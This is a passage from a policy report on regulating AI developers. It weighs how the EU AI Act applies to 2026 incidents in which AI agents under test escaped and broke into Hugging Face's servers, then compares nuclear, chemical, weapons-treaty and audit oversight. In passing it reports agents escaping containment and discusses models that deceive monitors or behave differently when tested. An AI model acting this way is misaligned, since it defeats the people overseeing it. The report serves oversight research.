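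Opponents of the exemption have at least three arguments. One is that Article 2(8) itself excludes testing in real-world conditions from the exemption, and a test that reaches a real company's servers is no longer confined to the laboratory. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the provision applies to a model that escapes from a supposedly closed environment. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked the Commission to clarify its view as soon as possible. The weakness of this argument is that the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and neither company meant to test anything on Hugging Face or on the three organisations. Still, it would be odd if developers had to follow the rules only when they planned to test in the real world, and not when a test got there by accident.

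The second argument is that some of the models had already been released. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol is on sale in Europe, so its provider has duties to secure it and report serious incidents. The dates support this argument, since OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could answer that the copies in the test had reduced safeguards and were not the product it sold, or that the unreleased model did most of the damage. Customers would also recognise the names of two of the three Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic has not said whether each test took place before or after the model's release.

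The third argument concerns the duty to assess risk. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would have little purpose if the law applied only after release. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the Commission's most promising argument, because it does not depend on treating an accident as a real-world test and it fits OpenAI's admission that it left a dangerous test without the monitoring it used elsewhere.

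Even this argument is much harder to apply to a model that never leaves the company than to one the company sells or is preparing to sell. OpenAI's research prototype may therefore be the hardest of the models for the Commission to regulate, although it drove the worst incident. If the rules were read to exclude such models, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house indefinitely and have no obligations to the AI Office for it.

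The duties had applied for a year, but all of these incidents began before the Commission's powers took effect, so the companies might dispute whether it can fine them for earlier conduct. An order to change how they run future tests would avoid that problem.

Küsters wants the Commission to say how companies should report serious incidents in pre-market tests, through the code, new guidance or a separate mechanism. He notes that independent air accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

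### Do the companies rely on it?

So far, only outside lawyers and analysts have made this argument publicly. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has publicly claimed that the exemption protects it. Neither company replied immediately when Bloomberg asked about the planned investigations. Their answers to the Commission are confidential, so either could have raised the argument there.

OpenAI came closest to claiming the exemption on 28 July, when it stressed that the prototype was never meant for release. Such a claim would depend partly on that fact, but OpenAI offered it to reassure readers about its upcoming products and drew no legal conclusion. It has since filed a report on the wiki and, if Euractiv is right, another on Hugging Face. The filings suggest that OpenAI was not sure the Act did not apply to its tests, because otherwise it would have had no need to file. But a cautious company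 can file a report without conceding that it had to, and The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation the wiki report was meant to satisfy.

### What would count as acceptance

This case bears more directly on internal systems than any other. In Europe, a regulator that can impose large fines is asking two developers about models they were testing internally, one of which will never be a product. The embedded evaluators that both companies have since invited in can also look at such models, but only on terms the companies agreed to. The American pre-release tests begin with a model that is about to be released, and California's quarterly reports on internal use go to an office that does not have to review them.

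Suppose the AI Office asks OpenAI for its records of the prototype from May and June, the period that METR and Redwood did not examine. OpenAI could hand over everything and acknowledge that the Act entitles the Commission to ask. It would then be accepting a binding check on an internal system, even though the records might support a fine. It could instead hand over the same records as a courtesy, while maintaining that the Act does not cover research. The Commission would get the same information this time, but OpenAI would keep the right to refuse after the next escape. OpenAI could also cite Article 2(8) and refuse to send anything.

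A lawsuit would not necessarily mean that a developer rejects the standard. It can accept that the Act covers its tests and still argue that its risk assessment was good enough or that the fine is too high. If it argues that the Commission had no authority to ask, it is rejecting the part of the standard that covers internal systems, even if it has spoken in favour of oversight elsewhere.

The companies' new safety rules offer another test of whether they would accept binding standards. Since the escape, OpenAI has required monitoring for all training by reward and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After an alert of the most severe kind, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Anthropic has promised to monitor its test transcripts continuously and to vet its testing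 partners more rigorously. Each company can relax these rules whenever it likes. The Commission could ask each company to commit formally to keeping them, with fines for breaking the commitment. A company that agreed would be obliged to do what it already says it does.

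## Industry self-inspection: nuclear operators and chemical makers

The checks on AI developers are too new to show whether companies will keep accepting them once the pressure fades. Two other industries wrote their own safety standards after disasters and have worked under them for decades. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chemical makers started a programme called Responsible Care after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. INPO sends inspectors into every plant and once helped to remove a company's chief executive, whereas Responsible Care at first let its members assess themselves.

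### How nuclear operators inspect each other

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island called for strict federal rules, but it also told the industry to set and police its own standards. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, was the first in-depth account of what followed. The title describes the operators' position, since an accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Each company therefore had a stake in how the others ran their reactors.

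INPO is a nonprofit, and most of its directors are chief executives of the companies it inspects. It is separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses plants and checks that they obey the law, and its standards often go further than the law does. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, studied INPO as a possible model for oil drilling and described how an evaluation works:

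1. INPO assembles a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for this one inspection.
2. The team studies the plant's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks on site. It watches operators at work and in simulator exercises, and it examines maintenance, engineering and attitudes to safety. It does not use a checklist, because INPO doesn't want plants to treat safety as a matter of ticking boxes.
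3. The team writes its report and reviews it with INPO's president. The plant must reply with a plan for fixing each problem.
4. INPO grades the site from 1 (best) to 5.
5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot.

INPO rates each site every two years. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a rating of 1, and 10–15% had a 3 or a 4. A rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

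The public never learns the grades. In its chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they trust inspectors to use the information privately. Members may not pass reports to outsiders and should keep them out of lawsuits. But INPO does share its reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the operators own together. NEIL covers damage at the plants themselves and charges less for sites with good grades. According to the oil spill commission, no company had ever tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to prove to NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and NEIL's board would soon discuss dropping it. This threat to a company's insurance makes INPO's standards binding in practice, even though membership is formally voluntary.

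If a company ignores INPO's findings, INPO's chief executive can raise them with the company's chief executive and then with its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company's membership. If inspectors find that a plant has broken federal rules, INPO tells the company to report the violation to the NRC, and makes sure the NRC learns of it if the company doesn't report it.

All this costs about $110 million a year, or an average of $5 million for each of the 22 members, and members' dues cover most of it. Brundage and colleagues expect the most demanding AI audits to cost a developer about as much as that average. Members also lend staff, and INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

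### Peach Bottom

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious safety problems at Peach Bottom, a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania. Some employees were sleeping on the job. The problems continued for more than two years, until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987 after learning that operators had been asleep in the control room.

Before the shutdown, Philadelphia Electric's executives could keep operating the reactors despite a bad report from INPO. Now the plant was earning nothing, and they needed the NRC's permission to restart it. INPO gave the NRC damning information about the company, and in 1988 its chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites Rees's account and says INPO orchestrated the firings. The oil spill commission says more cautiously that INPO "helped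 bring about" the change, and calls it a formative moment in INPO's rise.

Peach Bottom is usually cited as an example of INPO's power, but it also shows the limits of confidential peer pressure. INPO had identified the problem early and told the right people, but its opinion of the executives became decisive only when a regulator was deciding the plant's future.

It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made the industry as a whole, because the government also became much stricter after Three Mile Island and there is no way to observe the same period without INPO. INPO's chapter reports that accident rates and workers' radiation doses are near record lows, and that the typical plant can produce more than 93% of its maximum output. Private liability insurance had not been enough to prevent the Three Mile Island accident. Trout points out that a different insurer was already covering and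 monitoring the operators when it happened.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar reputation problem. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of it fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The industry's self-regulation programme, Responsible Care, began in Canada in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989 as a condition of membership.

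*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten principles and six codes for chemical makers, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to adopt these practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

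King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the emissions reports that factories file each year with the US government's Toxic Release Inventory, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and because these were large, they owned about a third of the facilities.

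A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They divided the pounds emitted of each chemical (e) by the size of the smallest spill, in pounds, that companies must report to the government (q), and added up the results:

weighted emissions = e₁/q₁ + e₂/q₂ + … + e₂₄₆/q₂₄₆

The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that emitted 10 pounds of arsenic would score 10, the same as one that emitted 50,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. The researchers then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and measured how far each plant was above or below this. A company's relative improvement was the yearly fall in its average score.

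In 1990, members were dirtier than other firms of their type, and over the next six years they improved more slowly. In a separate comparison of total emissions before and after 1990, non-members increased the yearly rate at which they cut emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by less than 2.

The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' improvement is stronger than the evidence that it slowed it down. When the researchers controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap in total emissions was statistically significant, but the gap in relative improvement no longer was. Members may also have looked dirtier in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and the programme may have contributed by drawing attention to companies outside it.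 The study measured routine pollution, not accidents, although an accident prompted the programme.

King and Lenox think some companies used membership as a "smoke screen". A polluter could join, look like a careful company to outsiders, and feel less pressure to improve. The early members of a voluntary scheme are not always the worst performers, though. The first AI companies to sign the 2023 White House commitments probably had better practices than those that signed later. In both cases, outsiders could learn little about a company's conduct from the fact that it had joined.

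Responsible Care did become stricter. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry association responded to the research by saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. The trade magazine Chemical Processing later called the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing remarkable. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care, and he cites a federal report. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 probably also contributed to the security rules.

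The new requirements show that an industry can come to accept outside checks it once did without. They are not in themselves evidence of lower emissions, and the study's data end in 1996, too early to test their effect. Researchers could expose the weakness of self-assessment only because a law already required chemical plants to publish their emissions, a duty AI developers don't have for their internal systems.

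### Could AI developers police each other?

Nuclear operators and chemical makers each had a shared reputation to protect, which helps explain why both industries acted but not why INPO had more force. King and Lenox point out that an industry can protect its reputation by trying to influence public opinion instead of fixing the underlying problem. Trout argues that AI developers are in the same position as the nuclear operators, because one careless company could cause a disaster that led to a backlash against all of them. He adds that the chance of a terrible mistake rises with the number of companies acting separately, even if they all mean well.

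The agent escapes of 2026 partly support his view, since Congress responded with bills that covered the whole industry. But an AI developer can also gain from a rival's accident if customers and recruits move to a company that seems safer. A utility in Ohio could not have gained Pennsylvania's customers this way after Three Mile Island.

Sanctions explain more of the difference. INPO could threaten a company's insurance and its executives' careers, while a chemical maker that ignored the codes faced only an offer of help. The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which includes every major developer except xAI, according to a Lawfare article. The Forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervision. The article proposes giving an industry body all three, on the model of FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

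*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) is more hopeful about voluntary bodies, arguing from aviation and nuclear power that they can make good use of companies' expertise. The case for using that expertise is strong, because INPO's inspectors know how to run a reactor. But expertise does not ensure that inspectors can make a company act on what they find, and INPO's inspectors could not do so at Peach Bottom until the NRC stepped in.

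Insurance could provide the missing enforcement. Trout proposes a law requiring leading developers to insure themselves against catastrophes, to encourage them to form a jointly owned insurer like the nuclear industry's NEIL. The insurer would inspect its members and charge careless ones more, and government approval would protect them from antitrust suits over their cooperation on safety. Trout works for AIUC, a start-up that insures AI products and might benefit from a larger market.

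The nuclear record suggests that the details of such a law would matter a great deal. Aashish Reddy, a commentator, says a US law gave nuclear operators a reason to watch each other by making them all share the cost of a major accident. But as Trout notes, Congress added this rule in 1975, and the operators did not create INPO or NEIL until after Three Mile Island. They were evidently less worried about a payment they might owe someday than about an actual accident and premiums they had to pay every year.

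INPO also had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox count two occasions when INPO had given the NRC its own assessment of a plant. It rarely needed to, because every company knew that the NRC could shut down a reactor. An AI industry body in the United States would have no comparable regulator to report its findings to, because the Commerce Department has no published safety standard for AI models to enforce. The European Commission is more like the NRC, and the regulator proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be too.

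INPO's peer inspectors may be the hardest part to copy. Most utilities sold electricity in separate areas at regulated prices, so they lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. Some now compete, and INPO says they still share safety information while keeping market data to themselves. But an AI developer's safety practices are much harder to separate from its trade secrets. An INPO-style team at Anthropic might include engineers from OpenAI and Google, who would spend two weeks learning how Anthropic trains and monitors its models. Anthropic did not let METR publish much of its evidence on this subject, partly to keep it from competitors. Permanent inspectors who could not return to a rival would be more acceptable, but an AI inspection body would probably have to match industry salaries to keep good staff, as INPO does, and AI companies pay far more than utilities.

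The oil industry had similar doubts after Deepwater Horizon. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* objected that drilling had too many companies and too many different methods for INPO's system to work, and that joint action by oil executives raised antitrust problems that regulated utilities largely avoided. AI fits the model better than oil in one respect, because there are only about five frontier developers and their chief executives could easily meet. It has the same problems as oil with antitrust and trade secrets.

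*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it shows that a policy won't transfer. The objection about detection is serious for peer inspection, because INPO knows where every reactor is, while an AI inspector would first have to establish which models a company was running. INPO can also compare plants by their emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, but AI developers have not agreed on any comparable measure of safety.

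*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear start-ups are now reluctant to join even INPO, although the reactor developer TerraPower has joined. If the others build reactors without joining, the older operators will share the consequences of any accident at plants they have no right to inspect. The six signers of the White House accord are already in that position with Microsoft and Amazon.

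## Weapons treaties that inspect private companies

Unlike most nuclear operators, chemical and drug companies compete worldwide, and in the 1990s governments proposed letting foreign inspectors into their factories. The main US chemical industry association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate approved in 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 but has no inspectors. When negotiators drafted a protocol to add them, the US drug industry opposed parts of it, and the US government rejected the whole protocol in 2001.

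### What the chemical treaty asks of companies

The chemical treaty sorts chemicals into lists, called schedules, by how close they are to being weapons. Senator Joseph Biden, who supported the treaty, gave figures for the United States at an April 1997 hearing, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). In the table, a precursor is an ingredient of a weapon.

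| Chemicals | Who has duties | US total |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use | Producers and users | 11 facilities |
| Schedule 2: direct precursors with limited commercial use | Producers and users, mostly above 1 ton | Fewer than 35 facilities |
| Schedule 3: indirect precursors with wide commercial use | Producers, importers and exporters above 30 tons | About 100 facilities |
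| Other "discrete organic chemicals" | Producers above 200 tons, or 30 tons for some types | Up to 1,800 companies |

Companies above these thresholds must declare what they make. About 90% of the roughly 2,000 American companies affected had to file only a short form. Oil refineries, explosives makers and plastics companies were exempt.

The treaty's international inspectorate checks the declarations through routine inspections. The Commerce Department expected it to visit about 40 commercial sites a year in the United States. Before a visit, the government and the inspectorate, with the company's help, would negotiate a "facility agreement" on where inspectors could go and what they could see.

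Challenge inspections deal with suspected cheating. Any member country can request one at any facility in another member country, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows as little as 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. The inspected country must give them access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival. The team cannot include nationals of the country that requested the inspection.

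A company cannot negotiate a facility agreement for an inspection it doesn't expect, so challenge inspections rely on managed access, which lets the host government protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If the government withholds anything, it must make "every reasonable effort" to answer the inspectors' concern another way.

### Why the chemical industry said yes

The Chemical Manufacturers Association let its members assess themselves under Responsible Care, yet it wanted international inspectors in their plants. Its president, Fred Webber, told the hearing that the association had worked on the treaty for nearly 20 years. It had helped draft the inspection and record-keeping rules and repeatedly put them through "live fire tests". Its top priority had been protecting business secrets.

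The industry had earlier been less confident. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman and an opponent of the treaty, quoted a 1989 speech in which Will Carpenter of Monsanto, an industry leader on the issue, said that a good treaty meant "significant losses of information that we consider confidential". Webber replied that negotiators had since fixed the problems and that Carpenter now strongly supported the treaty. If so, the industry was at first prepared to lose some secrets, and then used its place in the negotiations to reduce the loss.

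Trade was another reason. The treaty restricts trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that stay out, so American companies stood to lose business if the Senate refused to ratify. But the association's estimate of the potential loss kept changing. In 1996 it was $600 million a year in exports. In March 1997 it was at most $227 million, and at the hearing Webber said that the $500–600 million figure covered both imports and exports. Helms said that a single pesticide made up more than half of the reduced figure and that its buyers were mostly in countries that had not ratified either, and Webber did not have the numbers to answer him.

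Even $600 million would have been only about 1% of the industry's annual chemical exports, which were worth more than $60 billion. Webber said the estimates covered only a small part of the total, but the industry had been working on the treaty long before he made them. Trade probably wasn't the companies' original reason for supporting the treaty, but it probably made them more eager to see it ratified. It also helped that the companies did not make chemical weapons, so the ban itself cost them very little.

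Helms objected that the association spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who thought big companies could cope with the rules and would gain an advantage over small ones. The high thresholds address much of this concern, and a third of the association's members had sales below $100 million. But Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a member company, still worried that a visitor could learn the firm's process from the equipment's layout and operating temperatures.

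### The Senate's conditions

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Supporters and opponents had agreed on 28 conditions and dropped five others that would have prevented ratification, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*. Several of the conditions in the U.S. Senate (1997) resolution protect companies:

- No sample that inspectors collect in the United States may go to a foreign laboratory.
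- If a company refuses entry, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine inspection, or a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection.
- If an employee of the inspectorate leaks an American company's secrets and causes a financial loss, the United States must withhold half its yearly contribution unless the inspectorate waives that person's immunity or settles the matter.
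- The president must certify every year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are not significantly harming chemical, drug and biotechnology companies.

President Clinton certified the condition on samples, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 105-77*. The condition reassured companies, but if every country adopted it, inspectors could never send a suspicious sample to a laboratory outside the suspected country. The warrant rule could also slow down a challenge inspection, since another government's suspicion may not amount to probable cause. Congress was then slow to pass the law implementing the treaty at home, and the United States was not in full compliance for a while, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*.

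### Checking a plant without learning its process

Suppose a government suspects that a pesticide plant is secretly making sarin, a nerve agent on Schedule 1. The plant really makes only pesticide, but it uses a catalyst and a temperature that its competitors would love to know. Under the treaty's rules, a challenge inspection might go like this:

1. The managers give the inspectors a map of the site and point out which areas are commercially sensitive.
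2. Staff clear papers from the offices, cover the control panels and log off the computers that display temperatures.
3. The inspectors choose three of the twelve storage buildings at random and search them.
4. They take a sample from the reactor. The analysis may report only whether it contains listed chemicals or the substances they break down into.
5. The company keeps the inspectors out of the room where it prepares the catalyst, but lets them look in from the doorway to see that it contains no equipment for making sarin.

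The inspectors find no trace of sarin, its listed precursors or its breakdown products, and they do not learn the reactor's temperature, catalyst or pesticide yield. This works because sarin is a known molecule, so inspectors can test for it without knowing how the pesticide is made.

A sample contains more information than inspectors are supposed to take from it. Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the Senate hearing that in a mock inspection at a rocket propellant plant, samples taken outside the building revealed classified details of the propellant and how the plant made it. She added that an inspector could secretly collect a sample with a device disguised as a ballpoint pen. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that the Defense Department had developed procedures for escorts to control what the equipment showed. Bailey's example is good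 evidence of what a dishonest inspector could learn, so managed access needs trustworthy inspectors as well as covers and locked doors.

### Why drug companies resisted

The drug industry supported some weapons inspections. Its trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), joined the chemical associations in asking for approval of the chemical treaty, according to a speech in the U.S. Senate. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000), a joint paper by members of PhRMA and the Federation of American Scientists, reports that both groups supported yearly declarations and challenge investigations, two of the three main parts of the biological protocol. PhRMA rejected "non-challenge" visits, in which inspectors would come to a declared plant without any accusation against it,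 because it thought the risk to secrets and to a plant's reputation outweighed the benefit.

Secrets are harder to protect in biology than in bulk chemicals, where a small stolen sample is worth little, because a microbe can reproduce. A 1999 US law, quoted in an article by Klotz and colleagues, stated that one strain of bacteria could represent "a large proportion of a company's investment" and that losing it could cost billions of dollars. A presentation from UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, lists the contents of a biological plant's freezers and the confidential arrangement of its production line as things inspectors may not be able to examine.

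It is also harder for a company to prove that it is not making biological weapons than to prove that it is not making chemical ones. *Strengthening the BWC* (Tucker, 1998) explains that a militarily significant stock of a chemical weapon weighs many tons, while a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria are enough for an effective weapon. A 50-litre fermentor could produce a deadly arsenal within weeks, with equipment much like that used for vaccines, beer and yogurt. Inspectors also have to assess intent, because the treaty bans purposes more than substances. A company making a vaccine against botulinum toxin first produces a large quantity of the toxin, and an inspector who found it would have to judge what the company meant to do with it.

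A company that depended on the public's trust in its medicines therefore had reason to fear a false accusation. PhRMA wanted any challenge inspection to require approval by a three-quarters majority of the protocol's governing council, while the US government proposed a simple majority. The joint paper also proposed that plant managers, not government officials, decide what inspectors could see.

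The industry argued that friendly visits would catch nobody. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that the industry believed a cheat with advance notice could flush the equipment with bleach. Barbara Hatch Rosenberg, one of the scientists behind the joint paper, replied in an Arms Control Association article that visits would drive illegal work out of declared plants and into secret ones, where it would be riskier and more complicated. Visits could do this without catching anyone in the act, but her argument depends on other measures to find the secret plants.

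Practice inspections might have settled part of the dispute, as they had for the chemical industry. Drug companies' best-known experience was a Russian team's visit to a Pfizer plant in Indiana in February 1994, under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States. The State Department organised the visit badly, and companies became warier of foreign inspectors. The 1999 law called for trial visits and investigations at American sites, but critics were still complaining about the lack of trials when the talks ended. In 2004 industry experts working with CSIS were only planning trials to test whether inspectors could do their job without exposing trade secrets (CSIS, 2004). The drug industry had rejected non-challenge visits without good evidence on how much they would reveal.

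### Did industry kill the protocol?

Ambassador Donald Mahley announced in Geneva on 25 July 2001 that the US rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. He said the draft would not improve the country's ability to verify compliance and would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). The talks then collapsed (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

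BioCentury's *Bush revisits biowarfare treaty* (2001) attributes the withdrawal to the drug and biotechnology industries' fear of industrial espionage. Mahley denied this at a press conference (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001) and said that all the government's agencies had assessed whether the protocol would meet US security aims at an acceptable cost. He was unlikely to admit giving in to lobbyists, but other evidence supports his account.

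Tucker describes a government already divided in the mid-1990s. The departments of Defense, Energy and Commerce wanted less intrusive inspections, partly to protect military and biodefence secrets, while the National Security Council staff wanted stricter ones. In September 1997 PhRMA pressed the council's staff for a US position that would protect its members. A confrontation with Iraq over weapons inspections broke the deadlock in January 1998 by forcing a compromise. Even then, many in the Pentagon thought the treaty was essentially impossible to verify. Lacey (2001), a State Department official responsible for verification, raised similar doubts in testimony to Congress two weeks before the rejection.

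The industry was also less opposed to the protocol than the government eventually was. By August 2000, PhRMA's representatives were proposing a US law that could make the protocol acceptable to companies, although they still opposed non-challenge visits. A year later, Mahley said the United States could find no way to fix the text.

The government's doubts and its concern for its own secrets therefore seem to have mattered more than the drug companies' lobbying. But the industry probably contributed indirectly. Its demands for managed access and fewer visits weakened the inspections in the draft, which made it easier for officials to say that the protocol would not catch cheats.

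### Model weights, training methods and logs

AI developers could borrow several of these techniques. An inspector could test whether a model can help someone build a weapon without getting a copy of its weights. The company would keep the weights on its own computers, run tests the inspector had chosen, and let only the answers leave the building. This would be stricter than the Senate's rule on chemical samples. To prove that it had tested the same model its staff were using, the company could compare hashes of the two files. A hash is a short code that changes if even one number in the weights changes.

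The comparison with the pesticide plant fails because no one has a list of dangerous model weights to check against. Tests detect only the abilities they bring out, and a model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. A matching hash also does not rule out another copy that the company has not disclosed.

For training methods, the nearest equivalent of a covered control panel is a training record that omits how the company chose its data and designed its rewards. An inspector could still confirm how much computing power a training run used, when it stopped, and whether the company carried out its promised safety checks. That would be enough to enforce a threshold or verify a pause, but not to find out whether the rewards were teaching a model to deceive its monitors, because the inspector would have to study the rewards themselves. The inspector may therefore need to examine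 the developer's secrets, which was unnecessary for answering the question about sarin at the pesticide maker.

When the evidence an inspector needs is secret, the company has to show it to an inspector it trusts and restrict what the inspector may repeat, as Anthropic did when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Rivals and the public then have to trust the inspector's findings.

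Logs of internal use are better suited to random selection. An inspector could pick 200 sessions from a list of every time staff had used a model, and the company could black out product names and code before showing that its monitor had been running. If a fraction p of the sessions had no monitoring, the chance that a random sample of n sessions would miss them all is about:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of sessions were unmonitored, a sample of 200 would miss them about 13% of the time. If only one in a thousand was unmonitored, it would miss them about 82% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch repeated lapses in monitoring, but it would probably miss a single agent that escapes one night. It cannot catch sessions that the company left off the list, and the blacked-out code may contain the evidence that the agent was doing something dangerous.

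In these respects AI is more like biology than chemistry. A stolen copy of a model's weights, like a stolen strain, can give a rival most of what the owner spent years developing. A company could also delete a model or copy it elsewhere well before the chemical treaty's 108 hours were up, and the deleted or moved model might leave less trace than a chemical does in a pipe. Inspectors would therefore need tamper-evident records that began long before they arrived.

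AI developers also have more at stake than chemical makers did. Under the chemical treaty, companies had to show that they were not making something they had no wish to sell, while an AI inspection would examine a developer's main product and could delay it. Developers' best reason for optimism is that chemical companies also expected to lose secrets at first, but changed their minds after years of drafting and testing the rules. The embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI could serve as trial inspections for AI if the companies and evaluators published which safeguards worked, which secrets were hard to protect, and which questions the evaluators could not answer.

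## Company audits, factory audits and aircraft certification

Chemical weapons inspectors work for an international body, so a factory cannot replace one it finds too strict. An AI developer covered by the Illinois law will hire its own auditor and could replace a strict one. So could the companies that signed the White House accord. Listed companies already choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid their pollution auditors, until researchers changed the system for about half of the plants in an experiment. American aircraft makers go further and have their own employees do much of the government's checking.

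### Auditors before and after Enron

Investors cannot inspect a company's books, so they rely on an outside auditor's opinion of the published accounts. But the company pays the auditor, and may switch to a more agreeable firm if the auditor refuses to approve the accounts. Before 2002, many American audit firms also sold consulting to the companies they audited, so they had more income to lose if a client left. In 2000, the energy trader Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Enron was hiding much of its debt, and it collapsed in December 2001.

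Auditors also policed themselves. Les Brorsen of the audit firm Ernst & Young told Compliance Week that the profession had handled its own standards, inspections and discipline for 100 years. Congress ended this for auditors of listed companies with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, which made five main changes:

- A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them.
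- Auditors may not sell certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to companies they audit.
- A committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets its fee, instead of the managers.
- The chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify the accounts, and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.
- Under section 404, managers assess the company's internal controls, and the auditor gives an opinion on them.

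Section 404 most closely resembles what AI developers now face, since auditors also assess internal controls under the Illinois law and the accord. Companies complained about its cost in particular. Early studies cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Working?* put the average cost of compliance at $4.36 million to $7.8 million. That is at least seven times what Brundage and colleagues estimate for a basic AI audit, although compliance costs include more than the auditor's fee.

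*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and found that the Act's costs had weighed most heavily on smaller companies but had fallen over time. It also found that the Act had survived almost intact despite severe criticism, and that surveys of informed people suggested financial reporting had improved. According to a lawyer's summary in The D&O Diary (2014), many of the critics' dire predictions had not come true, but it was hard to show that the Act had done more good than harm. Opinion surveys are fairly weak evidence of audit quality, and researchers lacked a good comparison group because Congress had changed the rules for most listed companies within a few years.

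Few companies would have chosen the law, but they evidently got used to it. They still choose and pay their auditors, however. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly. Congress only required the partners in charge of an audit to rotate, so the firm could keep the client. The PCAOB later proposed rotating whole firms. *CFO* reported that one witness at a hearing denied any link between an auditor's long tenure and poor audits, while the law professor John Coffee wanted a thorough study of costs and benefits first. The board never adopted the rule.

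### The Gujarat experiment

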